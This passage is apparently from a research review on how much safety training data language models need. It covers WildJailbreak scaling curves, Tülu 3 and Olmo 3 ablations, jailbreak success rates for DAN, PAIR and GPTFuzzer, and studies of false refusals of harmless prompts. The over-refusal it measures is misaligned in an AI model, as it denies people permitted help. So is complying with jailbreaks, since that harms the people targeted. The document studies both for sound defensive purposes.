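| 10,000 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| 20,000 | 11.8% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 3.6% | 23.0% |
| 40,000 | 21.1% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 12.3% |
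| 60,000 | 28.6% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 14.3% |

The first 2,000 examples had by far the largest effect. Only half of them were refusals, so about 1,000 refusals, or 0.7% of the mix, reduced compliance with plain requests by a factor of ten. This fits the finding by Bianchi and colleagues that several hundred examples have a large effect, and it shows that safety data can work even when it makes up less than a few percent of the mix.

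The team's case for using more data rests on a combined score that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones:

$$S = \frac{(1 - \text{harmful compliance rate}) + (1 - \text{false refusal rate})}{2}$$

A model that either refuses everything or complies with everything scores 50%. With 2,000 safety examples, the score on disguised requests is about 90.9%, the average of 90.5% and 91.2%. *WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that scoring above 95% requires substantially more data, up to 60,000 examples.

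That number is the largest amount in this series, not a threshold, since the score on disguised requests had already reached 95.2% with 10,000 examples. Applying the same formula to HarmBench and the harmless XSTest prompts gives a score for plain requests of 92.8% with 2,000 examples and only 94.6% with 60,000. False refusals on XSTest lower this score, and they were already at 7.2% before the team added any safety data. The amount needed to pass 95% therefore depends heavily on which tests go into the average.

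False refusals on XSTest stayed between 6.8% and 8.8% throughout the series, whereas Bianchi and colleagues saw them rise as they added safety data. The obvious difference is that half of the WildJailbreak examples are harmless requests with helpful answers.

More safety data did not help with every topic. Compliance with requests for copyrighted text was 21.3% without safety data and between 27.5% and 37.5% with it, showing no clear trend.

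The curve for plain requests can be expected to flatten early because, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues argue, there are only so many fundamentally different dangerous requests, and refusals all sound much alike. Disguises vary much more, which may be why compliance with the DAN prompts kept falling until about 40,000 examples. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* also reports that safety gains shrink as more safety examples are added during later fine-tuning.

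These experiments also help separate the effect of the number of safety examples from that of their share of the training data, which most studies cannot do. The team ran a second series with all 300,000 general examples, and two amounts of safety data appear in both series. With 20,000 safety examples, the model complied with 4.6% of disguised requests when the safety share was 11.8%, and 4.3% when it was 6.3%. With 40,000, it complied with 4.5% at a share of 21.1% and 3.5% at 11.8%. In the larger mix, it complied with only three or four more plain requests out of 159. Halving the share therefore made little difference to refusals, perhaps because the model still saw each safety example twice. These were single runs, and the result may not hold for much smaller shares.

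The safety data did little harm to the model's general ability. With all 200,000 safety examples, its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10, and its accuracy on a broad knowledge test barely changed. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 35% to 33%.

### What each kind of example contributes

The team also trained models on only some of the four kinds, each time with the 300,000 filtered general examples.

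| Safety data added | Compliance, plain (HarmBench) | Compliance, disguised (WildJailbreak) | False refusals, disguised harmless | Compliance, DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
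| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 2.0% | 49.3% |
| Disguised harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 44.3% |

Training on plain requests hardly protected the model against disguised ones. It still complied with 57.5% of them, compared with 2.5% after training on disguised requests. In the series with 150,000 general examples, even 60,000 plain examples left compliance with disguised requests at 57.0%, while 2,000 disguised examples reduced it to 10.8%.

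Training only on disguised requests was not enough either. The model still complied with 20.8% of plain requests, even though these state their aim openly. It may have learned to treat the disguise itself as one of the signs that it should refuse.

The runs without harmless examples support this reading. When the safety data contained only harmful requests, the model refused 54.4% of the disguised harmless ones, even though it also trained on 300,000 general examples, nearly all of them helpful answers. Measuring false refusals only on XSTest, which contains only plain prompts, would have missed the problem. The same model's false refusal rate there was 10.0%, close to the 8.4% of the model without safety data.

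*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* also found that general data cannot fully replace harmless lookalikes. Restoring the share of general data fixed most of the false refusals, but the model still declined some requests about helping a friend in crisis. The developers solved this by repeating examples of good answers to such requests.

Adding disguised harmless requests to the disguised harmful ones also made the model better at refusing, cutting compliance with the DAN prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%. This is probably because a model trained only on harmful disguised requests can learn to refuse by recognizing the style of WildJailbreak prompts, which does not help much with jailbreaks in another style. When harmless prompts share that style, the model has to use the request itself to decide whether to refuse. The larger number of examples is probably not the cause, because a run with only 40,000 disguised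 examples, half of them harmless, cut DAN compliance to 10.3%.

### Tests from other sources

The biggest reservation about these results is that the team built the held-out disguised prompts, 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless, from the same collection of jailbreak tactics as the training data. *ReSI* (2026), a later study that trains on WildJailbreak, accordingly labels the test set "in-distribution safety" and uses other benchmarks to measure resistance to harder attacks.

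A test from the same source as the training data can make a model look much safer against jailbreaks in general than it is. As one of its baselines, the team trained a model on the general mix plus existing DAN jailbreak data. Compliance with the DAN test prompts fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but compliance with the WildJailbreak prompts only fell from 71.0% to 68.3%.

Training on all four kinds of WildJailbreak data clearly taught the model something more general than the style of its training prompts. It lowered compliance with the DAN prompts to 14.0%, further than training on the DAN data did. It also raised refusals on JailbreakTrigger, a set of simpler jailbreak templates from another benchmark, from 60.0% to 86.8%.

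Small amounts of safety data look less effective on the outside tests, however. With 2,000 safety examples, the model complied with 9.5% of the WildJailbreak prompts but 33.7% of the DAN prompts. Disguised training examples also have less of an advantage on the DAN prompts. Compliance was 42.0% after 2,000 disguised examples, about the same as the 46.3% after 60,000 plain ones. The DAN results are the best argument for using tens of thousands of examples, since the first 2,000 produced most of the improvement on the WildJailbreak prompts.

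Both DAN and JailbreakTrigger use fixed prompts, which are easier to resist than an attacker who adapts. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildJailbreak and attacked it in several ways. According to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, the training cut the success rate of GPTFuzzer, which generates variants of human-written jailbreak templates, from 86% to 6%. The success rate of PAIR, an adaptive attack, fell only from 74% to 67%. The HarmBench classifier gave lower rates for PAIR, 42% before training and 31% after, but it also showed a far smaller improvement against PAIR than against GPTFuzzer. Training on a very large set of fixed disguises therefore seems to protect well against templates but poorly against attacks that keep rewriting the prompt.

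### Whether fewer, better examples can do the same

Large safety datasets existed before WildJailbreak, but they worked badly for instruction tuning. *WildTeaming at Scale* tested two that were built for preference tuning, training the model to imitate the preferred answer in each pair. Anthropic's HH-RLHF lowered compliance with plain harmful requests from 59.1%, the rate without safety data, to 45.3%, but raised false refusals on XSTest from 8.4% to 14.0%. Safe-RLHF raised compliance to 77.4%. Mixing both datasets with the DAN data resulted in 66.0% compliance.

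The team suspected that these datasets show only which of two answers is better. If both answers to a request for malware contain malware, the preferred one is still a bad example. They did not test this, but it fits the lack of refusals that Bianchi and colleagues noticed in Anthropic's red-team data.

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) provide more direct evidence from preference tuning. They applied DPO to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with increasingly large samples of PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset, and measured compliance under a jailbreak that discourages refusal. They then repeated the experiment using only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

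| Preference pairs | Compliance, all pairs | Compliance, only safe/unsafe pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,406 | – | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Each increase in data from 200 pairs upward helped, much as in the WildJailbreak series, though the larger samples also had the advantage of more training steps. But 5,406 clear pairs worked better than all 63,094. The same was true on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where compliance was 0% with the clear pairs and 12.5% with the full set. On the small Qwen model, some of the gain came from refusing more requests in general. With the clear pairs, its false refusals on XSTest rose from 47.6% to 69.2%. The Llama model had no such increase.

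The content of the answers can also matter more than their number. Cao and colleagues rewrote WildJailbreak answers so that the model first summarizes the answer it would give, checks it against a safety policy, and then answers or refuses. Users see only the final answer or refusal. The idea is that the aim of a disguised request tends to become obvious once the model drafts an answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 63,000 of these rewritten examples and compared it with the same model trained on the original 262,000. Llama Guard classified 75.5% of the first model's answers as safe, averaged over plain requests and seven kinds of attack, compared with 64.9% for the second. Against PAIR, the rates were 45.7% and 27.8%. The first model did worse against GPTFuzzer, where the HarmBench classifier rated 75.1% of its answers safe, compared with 99.4% for the second. Adding about 17,000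 examples to the smaller set, most of them based on other jailbreak methods, raised the average from 75.5% to 89.5%.

This comparison shows that 63,000 examples with a drafted answer and a check can beat 262,000 ordinary ones. It does not refute the WildJailbreak scaling curve, because the two datasets differ in their answers as well as their size. It also doesn't show how well 63,000 ordinary refusals would have worked.

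Cao and colleagues also report that 500 of their examples worked nearly as well as the full set of 80,000. They trained on the small sets for 15 passes instead of two and, to save time, left out the attacks that adapt to the model. Their starting model had already been through instruction tuning and refused 97% of plain harmful requests, as measured by the HarmBench classifier. The examples therefore mostly had to extend existing refusal behavior to disguised requests, whereas Llama 2 7B had to learn to refuse from scratch.

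The same goes for the smallest subset of WildJailbreak that anyone has reported to work well. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They trained a small classifier to estimate how likely a model was to refuse, based on its internal activity. For many harmful requests, the estimate stayed high while the model reasoned, then dropped sharply just before it answered. The model had apparently detected the harm but complied anyway. From 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, they selected the 700 with the largest drops.

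Training on these 700 examples cut the 7B model's compliance with plain requests from 31.2% to 3.0%, compared with 1.0% after training on all 40,000. Its compliance with disguised requests fell from 38.0% to 6.0% with the selected examples and to 1.0% with the full set. An 8B model complied with 6.0% and 2.0% of disguised requests, respectively. The selected examples gave most of the benefit, but three to six times as many disguised requests succeeded as with the full set, even though the test prompts came from the same source as the training data. Yin and colleagues did not compare their selection with 700 random examples, so some of its success may reflect how little data these models needed.

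## Removing the safety data from a full training recipe: Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Most experiments so far add safety examples to a general instruction dataset and stop after one round of training. A developer preparing a model for release trains it on many skills at once, then continues with preference tuning and reinforcement learning, either of which might weaken what the safety examples taught. Tülu 3 is useful here because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published its data and the model from every stage, and its developers tested training without the safety data.

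### The safety data in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. It applies instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model only if a program can confirm that its answer is correct. The instruction-tuning mix covers mathematics, programming, general chat and several other skills. Safety examples from three datasets make up 11.8% of the mix.

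| Dataset | Prompts | Main content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | Plain and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | The same kinds of request, some of them from real users |
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | Requests to decline for various reasons, plus lookalikes to answer |

About half of the full WildJailbreak dataset is harmless, so a representative sample of 50,000 would contain about 25,000 harmful requests. Lambert and colleagues do not say how many of the 110,983 examples are refusals of harmful requests, but the number is probably far below the total.

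CoCoNot is the least focused on harm. Besides unsafe requests, it covers requests that lack necessary information, requests for things the model cannot do, questions with no definite answer, and questions that treat the model as a person. Training a model to ask for missing details probably teaches it little about refusing to help with fraud. The dataset also includes contrastive prompts, which the model should answer normally even though they resemble the ones it should decline. Lambert and colleagues found that adding these prompts helped keep the model from refusing safe requests, but they give no figure for the effect.

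The 11.8% share came from tuning the data mix for performance across skills, not from searching for the smallest amount of safety data that works. The team first built a separate mix for each skill and kept whatever scored best. It then combined these mixes, added or removed datasets to improve weak skills, and cut down the largest datasets. This process left WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix with 50,000 prompts each.

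### The model without safety data

Once the mix was final, the team retrained the 8B model several times, each time leaving out one part of the data. The table shows the results after instruction tuning. The overall average covers twelve scores, including safety. The averages for the other eleven are calculated from the published results. HumanEval tests programming, DROP tests reading comprehension, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs.

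| Data removed | Overall average | Safety | Average of the other eleven | HumanEval | DROP | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.1 | 93.1 | 57.1 | 86.2 | 61.3 | 72.8 |
| The three safety datasets | 58.0 | 74.7 | 56.5 | 84.5 | 59.4 | 71.0 |
| WildChat (real conversations with GPT-4) | 58.9 | 95.2 | 55.6 | 85.3 | 59.3 | 70.1 |
| Persona data (synthetic mathematics, code and precise instructions) | 58.6 | 93.9 | 55.3 | 84.5 | 62.2 | 53.6 |
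| Mathematics | 58.2 | 93.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 | 60.9 | 70.6 |

The safety score is the average percentage of prompts that the model handled correctly across six benchmarks, which means refusing harmful requests and, on two of the benchmarks, also answering harmless ones. Without the safety datasets, the score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, so the error rate rose from 6.9% to 25.3%. None of the other removals lowered the score, so the missing safety data is the obvious cause.

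This ablation compares training on all 110,983 safety examples with training on none, so it does not show how few would be enough. The result would look the same if 5,000 of them had produced nearly all of the effect. WildJailbreak's scaling curve, in which the first 2,000 examples had by far the largest effect, suggests that many of the Tülu 3 examples may be unnecessary. Lambert and colleagues also trained on smaller samples of the whole mix, but this reduced the safety and general data together, and they discuss only the average score and skills such as mathematics.

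The ablation also removes the three safety datasets together and reports a single safety score. It therefore cannot show whether CoCoNot mattered as much as WildJailbreak, or whether the model without safety data failed mainly on disguised requests, as the WildJailbreak experiments suggest.

### Whether safety is "orthogonal" to other skills

Lambert and colleagues describe the safety data as "generally orthogonal" to their other datasets, meaning that it affects safety and little else. Removing it lowered the overall average by 2.1 points, but most of that drop came from the safety score itself. Safety is one of the twelve scores in the average, so its fall of 18.4 points lowered the average by about 1.5 points. The other eleven scores fell by only about 0.6 points on average, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 points when any of the other three parts of the data was removed.

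Although the average change was small, some scores fell more. HumanEval, HumanEval+ (a version of HumanEval with stricter checks), DROP and IFEval each fell by between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The score on a test of truthfulness fell by 1.3 points. Both mathematics scores rose slightly.

Most of these falls look like noise or a general effect of having less data. HumanEval and HumanEval+ share the same problems, so they are nearly the same result. IFEval fell further when the team removed mathematics or WildChat, neither of which was meant to teach precise instruction following. HumanEval fell by 1.7 points without the safety data and by the same amount without the persona data, which includes about 35,000 Python problems. Safety examples are unlikely to help with programming as much as Python problems do.

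The comparison also favors the full mix because the first row of the table shows the best of five runs. The team trained the 8B model with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, and published the best model. The overall averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. An ablated model from a single run would probably score 0.2 or 0.3 points below the published model even if the missing data were useless. The half-point loss outside safety is only slightly larger than that. Lambert and colleagues report seed variation only for the overall average, and individual benchmarks probably vary more.

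They also tested the ablated models on benchmarks they had not looked at during development. On a new test of following precise instructions, the models with and without safety data both scored 17.6%. On a harder programming test, they scored 11.5% and 10.8%, a difference of one problem out of 148. These results support the claim that safety data, at this share of the training mix, does not affect other skills.

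That result may not hold when safety data makes up a much larger share of the mix. In *Olmo 3*, which describes a later family of Ai2 models, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested adding data instead of removing it. They added up to 100,000 examples from one category at a time to a base mix of 100,000, so safety data could make up about half of the total. Adding safety data to a general instruction mix lowered HumanEval from 23.2 to 14.0 and IFEval from 61.7 to 56.0. Adding examples of precise instruction following lowered HumanEval almost as far, to 14.6, so safety data was not uniquely harmful.

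Adding safety data instead to a mix of reasoning examples raised IFEval from 35.7 to 40.9 and a measure of chat quality from 19.0 to 33.0, probably because the base mix contained almost no ordinary conversation and the safety examples supplied some. Two programming scores still fell, by 3.7 and 1.6 points. These comparisons include no safety scores, so they show only how the safety data affected other abilities.

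Although safety data had little effect on other skills, other data may affect safety. The safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2 when the team removed WildChat, but a two-point change in a single run is weak evidence.

### Why the safety score was still 74.7

The Tülu 3 model trained without any safety dataset scored 74.7, almost the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had been through Meta's safety training and scored 75.2 on the same tests. By contrast, Llama 2 7B complied with most plain harmful requests when the WildJailbreak team trained it without a safety dataset, but the team had also removed refusals from its general data.

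Credit for answering harmless prompts explains only a modest part of the 74.7. XSTest has 250 safe prompts out of 450, so a model that complies with everything would score 55.6% on it. The WildJailbreak test has 210 harmless prompts and 2,000 harmful ones, so the same model would score 9.5% if every prompt counts equally, or 50% if the two groups count equally. It would score zero on the other four benchmarks, so its average across all six would be about 11 or 18, respectively.

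The base model may also contribute, if it already tends to decline some harmful requests. Lambert and colleagues do not test this, but their comparisons with other models give a rough idea. RLHFlow SFT V2 and MAmmoTH2, which other groups tuned from Llama 3.0 or 3.1 at the same size, scored only 43.5 and 47.8. Both received the same credit for harmless prompts and started from a very similar base model. Something else must therefore have raised the Tülu 3 model's score by nearly 30 points, unless the other two training sets erased safe behavior that the Tülu 3 data left intact.

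Refusals in the general chat data are the best candidate. The mix contains 100,000 WildChat conversations between real users and GPT-4, along with smaller sets such as Open Assistant. Some of these users were clearly trying to jailbreak the model. Before the team cleaned the data, 54% of the DAN jailbreak prompts overlapped with prompts in WildChat. GPT-4's replies to such users presumably include many refusals.

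Results from an older Ai2 model support this explanation. This 8B model was trained on the Tülu 2 instruction set, in which the WildJailbreak team found hidden refusals. It scored 70.7 on the Tülu 3 safety tests, close to the 74.7 of the Tülu 3 model trained without safety data.

The rise to 95.2 without WildChat doesn't rule out WildChat as a source of refusals, because that run still had all three safety datasets. Their many better examples of refusal make the ones in WildChat largely unnecessary, and removing GPT-4's replies to successful jailbreaks may have raised the score. Removing WildChat and the safety datasets together would have been a fairer test. Of the three explanations, the ablations test only the one about chat data, and only indirectly.

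### How much the safety score can show

Ai2 kept some benchmarks unseen during development for every skill except safety. The team therefore chose its data while watching scores on the same safety benchmarks it later reported, so it had no unseen safety benchmark to check whether it had fitted the data to those tests.

Those tests also share sources with the training data. Two of the six benchmarks are the test sets of WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, which also supplied 100,000 of the training prompts. WildGuard, the classifier used to label answers as refusals or non-refusals, also comes from the WildGuardMix project.

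The team did remove direct overlap. It counted a test prompt as matching a training prompt if more than half of the test prompt's tokens fell within eight-token runs that the two shared. By this measure, WildGuardMix originally overlapped with 39.7% of the DAN prompts and 19.0% of the JailbreakTrigger prompts, and WildJailbreak overlapped with 6.3% of the HarmBench prompts. Removing the matches shrank each training set by only about 1%. This kind of matching can miss paraphrases and prompts that share only a generator's general style. The team also tried matching by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject.

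The average also gives much more weight to refusing harmful prompts than to answering harmless ones. A model that refused every prompt would score 100% on four benchmarks and 44.4% on XSTest. That model's overall safety score would be about 82 or 89, depending on how the WildJailbreak test counts its two groups, which is close to the finished Tülu 3 8B model's 85.5. Tülu 3 scores over 90% on XSTest, so it does not refuse everything, but the average alone could not show this.

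### Safety after preference tuning and reinforcement learning

The 93.1 belongs to a model that Ai2 published as an intermediate step. Safety then fell during DPO and again during RLVR.

| Benchmark | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Final 8B model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 86.2 |
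| XSTest | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 78.8 |
| WildJailbreak test | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| DAN | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 45.0 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 75.2 |

Scores fell most on disguised requests. The DAN score fell by 26 points, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the average. Refusals of plain requests fell much less. On HarmBench, the final model still refused at least 96% of requests in five of the seven categories, but its refusal rate for misinformation requests fell from 100% to 79.6%.

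The XSTest score rose over the same period. The score counts correct answers to both safe and unsafe prompts, so the rise suggests fewer false refusals. The later training seems to have made the model more willing to help in general, which reduced false refusals but also let more jailbreaks succeed.

A plausible reason is how the team built its preference data. Several models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-rated answer became the preferred one in the training pair. None of the ratings measured harm, and the honesty instructions listed refusing to answer as a sign of uncertainty. A detailed, accurate answer to a harmful request could therefore score higher than a refusal, and DPO would then train the model to prefer it. Lambert and colleagues did not test this explanation. DPO itself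 is unlikely to be the cause, because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used it to make models safer with pairs in which the preferred answer was always the safe one.

RLVR then rewarded the model for solving math problems correctly and following precise instructions. It did not reward refusals, so nothing in this stage directly counteracted the loss of safety.

The 70B model declined similarly, from 94.4 to 89.0 to 88.3, and its DAN score fell from 93.7 to 67.7. The 405B model started lower, at 87.7, and ended at 86.7. The lower start is surprising because Meta had found that larger Llama 3 models needed proportionally less safety data. One possible reason is that Ai2 trained the 405B model with batches of 256 instead of 128, which halved the number of weight updates over the same number of passes through the data.

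A developer who measured safety only after instruction tuning would have overestimated the finished 8B model's safety score by almost eight points. Whether 110,983 safety examples were enough therefore depends partly on the training that followed.

### The same safety prompts in Olmo 3

Ai2 reused the Tülu 3 safety prompts for Olmo 3, whose base models it pretrained itself. The two main branches of the family are Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

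| | Tülu 3 8B | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Olmo 3 Think 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety examples in instruction tuning | 110,983 | 110,295 | 89,642 |
| All examples in instruction tuning | 939,344 | 2,152,112 | 2,268,468 |
| Safety share | 11.8% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Safety score after instruction tuning | 93.1 | 89.5 | 65.8 |
| After DPO | 87.2 | 89.9 | 67.7 |
| Final model | 85.5 | 87.6 | 70.7 |

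The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 scores come from slightly different test setups. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 75.0 in the Tülu 3 comparison and 73.4 in the Olmo 3 comparison, so small differences between the two recipes' scores mean little.

Olmo 3 Instruct's instruction-tuning mix had 110,295 safety examples, almost as many as Tülu 3's. They made up less than half as large a share of the mix, but the final model was about as safe. This agrees with the WildJailbreak experiments, in which halving the share made little difference when the number of examples stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Olmo 3 Instruct received safety training twice. Its instruction tuning started from the Think model, which Ettinger and colleagues chose because it improved the model's other skills. The Think model had already trained on 89,642 safety examples, which used much the same prompts with reasoning attached.

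The difference in the number of safety examples is far too small to explain the gap between Think and Instruct. Think had about four fifths as many safety examples as Instruct, at a similar share of the data, but scored 24 points lower after instruction tuning. The safety prompts for both came from the same three datasets, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for Think, while GPT-4.1 wrote new answers for Instruct to replace those from older models.

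DeepSeek-R1 is a questionable teacher for this purpose, since Zhang and colleagues found that training a model on its usual reasoning left the model vulnerable to attack. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the reasoning for problems such as repetition and incomplete answers, but they do not mention checking whether the answers were safe. Training on long reasoning could also make a model less safe regardless of the quality of the safety data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that quality.

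DPO had mixed effects on safety in Olmo 3. In many of the preference pairs, the better answer came from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, whether or not either was safe. Training on these pairs should move a model's safety toward that of Qwen3 32B, and the 32B results are consistent with this. During DPO, Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B's safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9, toward the 81.6 that Qwen3 32B scored without reasoning. Olmo 3 Think 32B rose slightly, from 64.8 to 65.3, toward the 69.0 that Qwen3 32B scored with reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the 7B Instruct model, whose score hardly changed.

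Reinforcement learning can also make a model safer. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 68.8 on safety after 750 steps of it. The team continued to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, which scored 83.6. The listed training data for this stage includes no safety dataset, but it does include 7,129 prompts from the Tülu 3 instruction mix. These may have included a few hundred safety prompts, which might have contributed to the gain of nearly 15 points.

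### An outside test of Olmo 3

Ai2 reported all of these scores on its own models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of the published 7B models from different stages of Olmo 3. They used prompts from SORRY-Bench and from AILuminate, a set of harmful requests from the industry group MLCommons. They took one answer to each prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether it gave substantial harmful help. The table shows how often the final answer, excluding any visible reasoning, was unsafe.

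| Olmo 3 7B model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after instruction tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

By far the largest improvement came before preference tuning. In the Instruct branch, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after two rounds of instruction tuning. These figures do not separate the effect of the safety examples from that of the two million others, because Ai2 published no version of Olmo 3 trained without the safety examples. The base model's rate is also hard to interpret, because an answer counts as safe if it gives no real help, even when the model has not refused, and because Ai2 had already included some instruction data in the last part of pretraining.

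The Instruct model again became somewhat less safe in the later stages. On SORRY-Bench its unsafe rate rose from 3.0% to 3.9%, a difference of about four answers out of 440, which could easily be chance. On AILuminate the rate doubled, an increase of about 60 unsafe answers out of 1,200. Latif and colleagues found that DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches and that reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, though not back to the level of the Instruct model after instruction tuning. In Ai2's own tests, however, DPO slightly improved Think's safety.

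The final Think and Instruct models also differ by only 3.7 percentage points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate, compared with 17 in Ai2's safety average. This is probably because the original SORRY-Bench requests are plain, whereas Ai2's average has traditionally given jailbreaks a lot of weight. The Think model may have learned to refuse plain requests almost as well as Instruct but remained much easier to jailbreak.

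Latif and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of experimental models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning or any of the three safety datasets. The version trained on general chat, where another model rated the quality of each answer, gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. Rewarding helpful answers without teaching refusals apparently made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

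The version trained only to follow precise instructions had an unsafe rate of 10.3%, but this low rate may not reflect refusals. In an experiment with the same kind of reward, Lambert and colleagues saw a model answer a request for five paragraphs with the words "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on. A similar answer to a harmful request would count as safe, even though the model had not learned to refuse.

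## Experiments that change what the examples say: false refusals

The content of the safety answers may explain part of the gap between Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3 Instruct, but too much else differed between the two models to be sure. Several teams have run more controlled comparisons. They kept the number of harmful prompts fixed and changed the answers or added harmless prompts. Most of them wanted to reduce false refusals, which Bianchi and colleagues had found increased each time they added safety data.

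### Splitting a refusal into a sentence and a reason

Most refusals in the dataset from Bianchi and colleagues open with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", and then give a reason, such as danger or illegality. In a sample of 256 answers, 222 followed this pattern. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim tested which of the two parts causes false refusals.

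They took 256 harmful prompts from the dataset and had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, rewrite the answers in several ways. They then trained a fresh copy of a base model on each version, along with the same 1,024 general examples from Alpaca. Safety examples made up 20% of every training set, and only the answers to the harmful prompts differed.

Two of the versions that kept only the reason differed in how specific it was. For a request to research ways of making counterfeit money, the specific reason began "Counterfeiting money is illegal", and the generic one began "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal". The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain plain harmful requests, while OKTest, like the safe half of XSTest, contains harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words.

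| Safety answers in training | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, MaliciousInstruct | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest | Harmless prompts answered, OKTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal sentence, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Refusal sentence in the middle of the reason | 3% | 3% | 58% | 52% |
| Reason, then refusal sentence | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Refusal sentence alone | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
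| Reason alone | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason alone, generic | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reason alone, naming the request | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Dropping the refusal sentence raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 39% to 80%, while harmful compliance stayed between 2% and 6%. The other three base models behaved similarly, with the share of harmless prompts answered rising from 49% to 75% for Mistral-7B, from 44% to 68% for Gemma-2-9B and from 37% to 65% for Qwen2.5-7B. Four more models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, gained 19 to 37 percentage points.

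When asked how to blow up a house, the model trained only on reasons replied that this is highly illegal and dangerous, and suggested professional help for any problem with the house. Because keyword matching misses such refusals, Kim and Kim used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a judge. For harmless prompts, they told it to count any disclaimer or ethical warning as a refusal, even if help followed. The judge's labels under this strict standard agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.81), but the standard makes their XSTest figures look worse than those in other studies. Under a looser standard, the 71% in the table would have been 81%.

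The reasons-only model complied with slightly more of the MaliciousInstruct requests, 6% compared with 2%, but the difference may be an artifact of the judge. When Kim and Kim rescored the answers with GPT-5.1, the gap between the two versions was at most three points on any of the four models, and neither version was consistently safer. General ability didn't consistently drop, although Qwen's score on a set of math problems ranged from 69% to 82% depending on the version.

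All the versions did worse on harder tests. On HarmBench, Llama complied with 25% of the requests after training on the reason, with or without the refusal sentence, and with 31% after training on the sentence alone. Average compliance over HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, WildJailbreak and JailbreakBench was 20% with the reason alone, 21% with both parts and 25% with the sentence alone. So removing the sentence did not make the model less safe. But the rates of 2% to 6% were low largely because the test prompts were easy, and after training on 256 refusals the model still complied with many harmful requests.

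### Why a stock sentence spreads to harmless requests

Kim and Kim suspect that if every harmful prompt leads to the same opening, the model can learn to produce that opening when it sees a word like "kill" or "shoot", without working out what the user wants.

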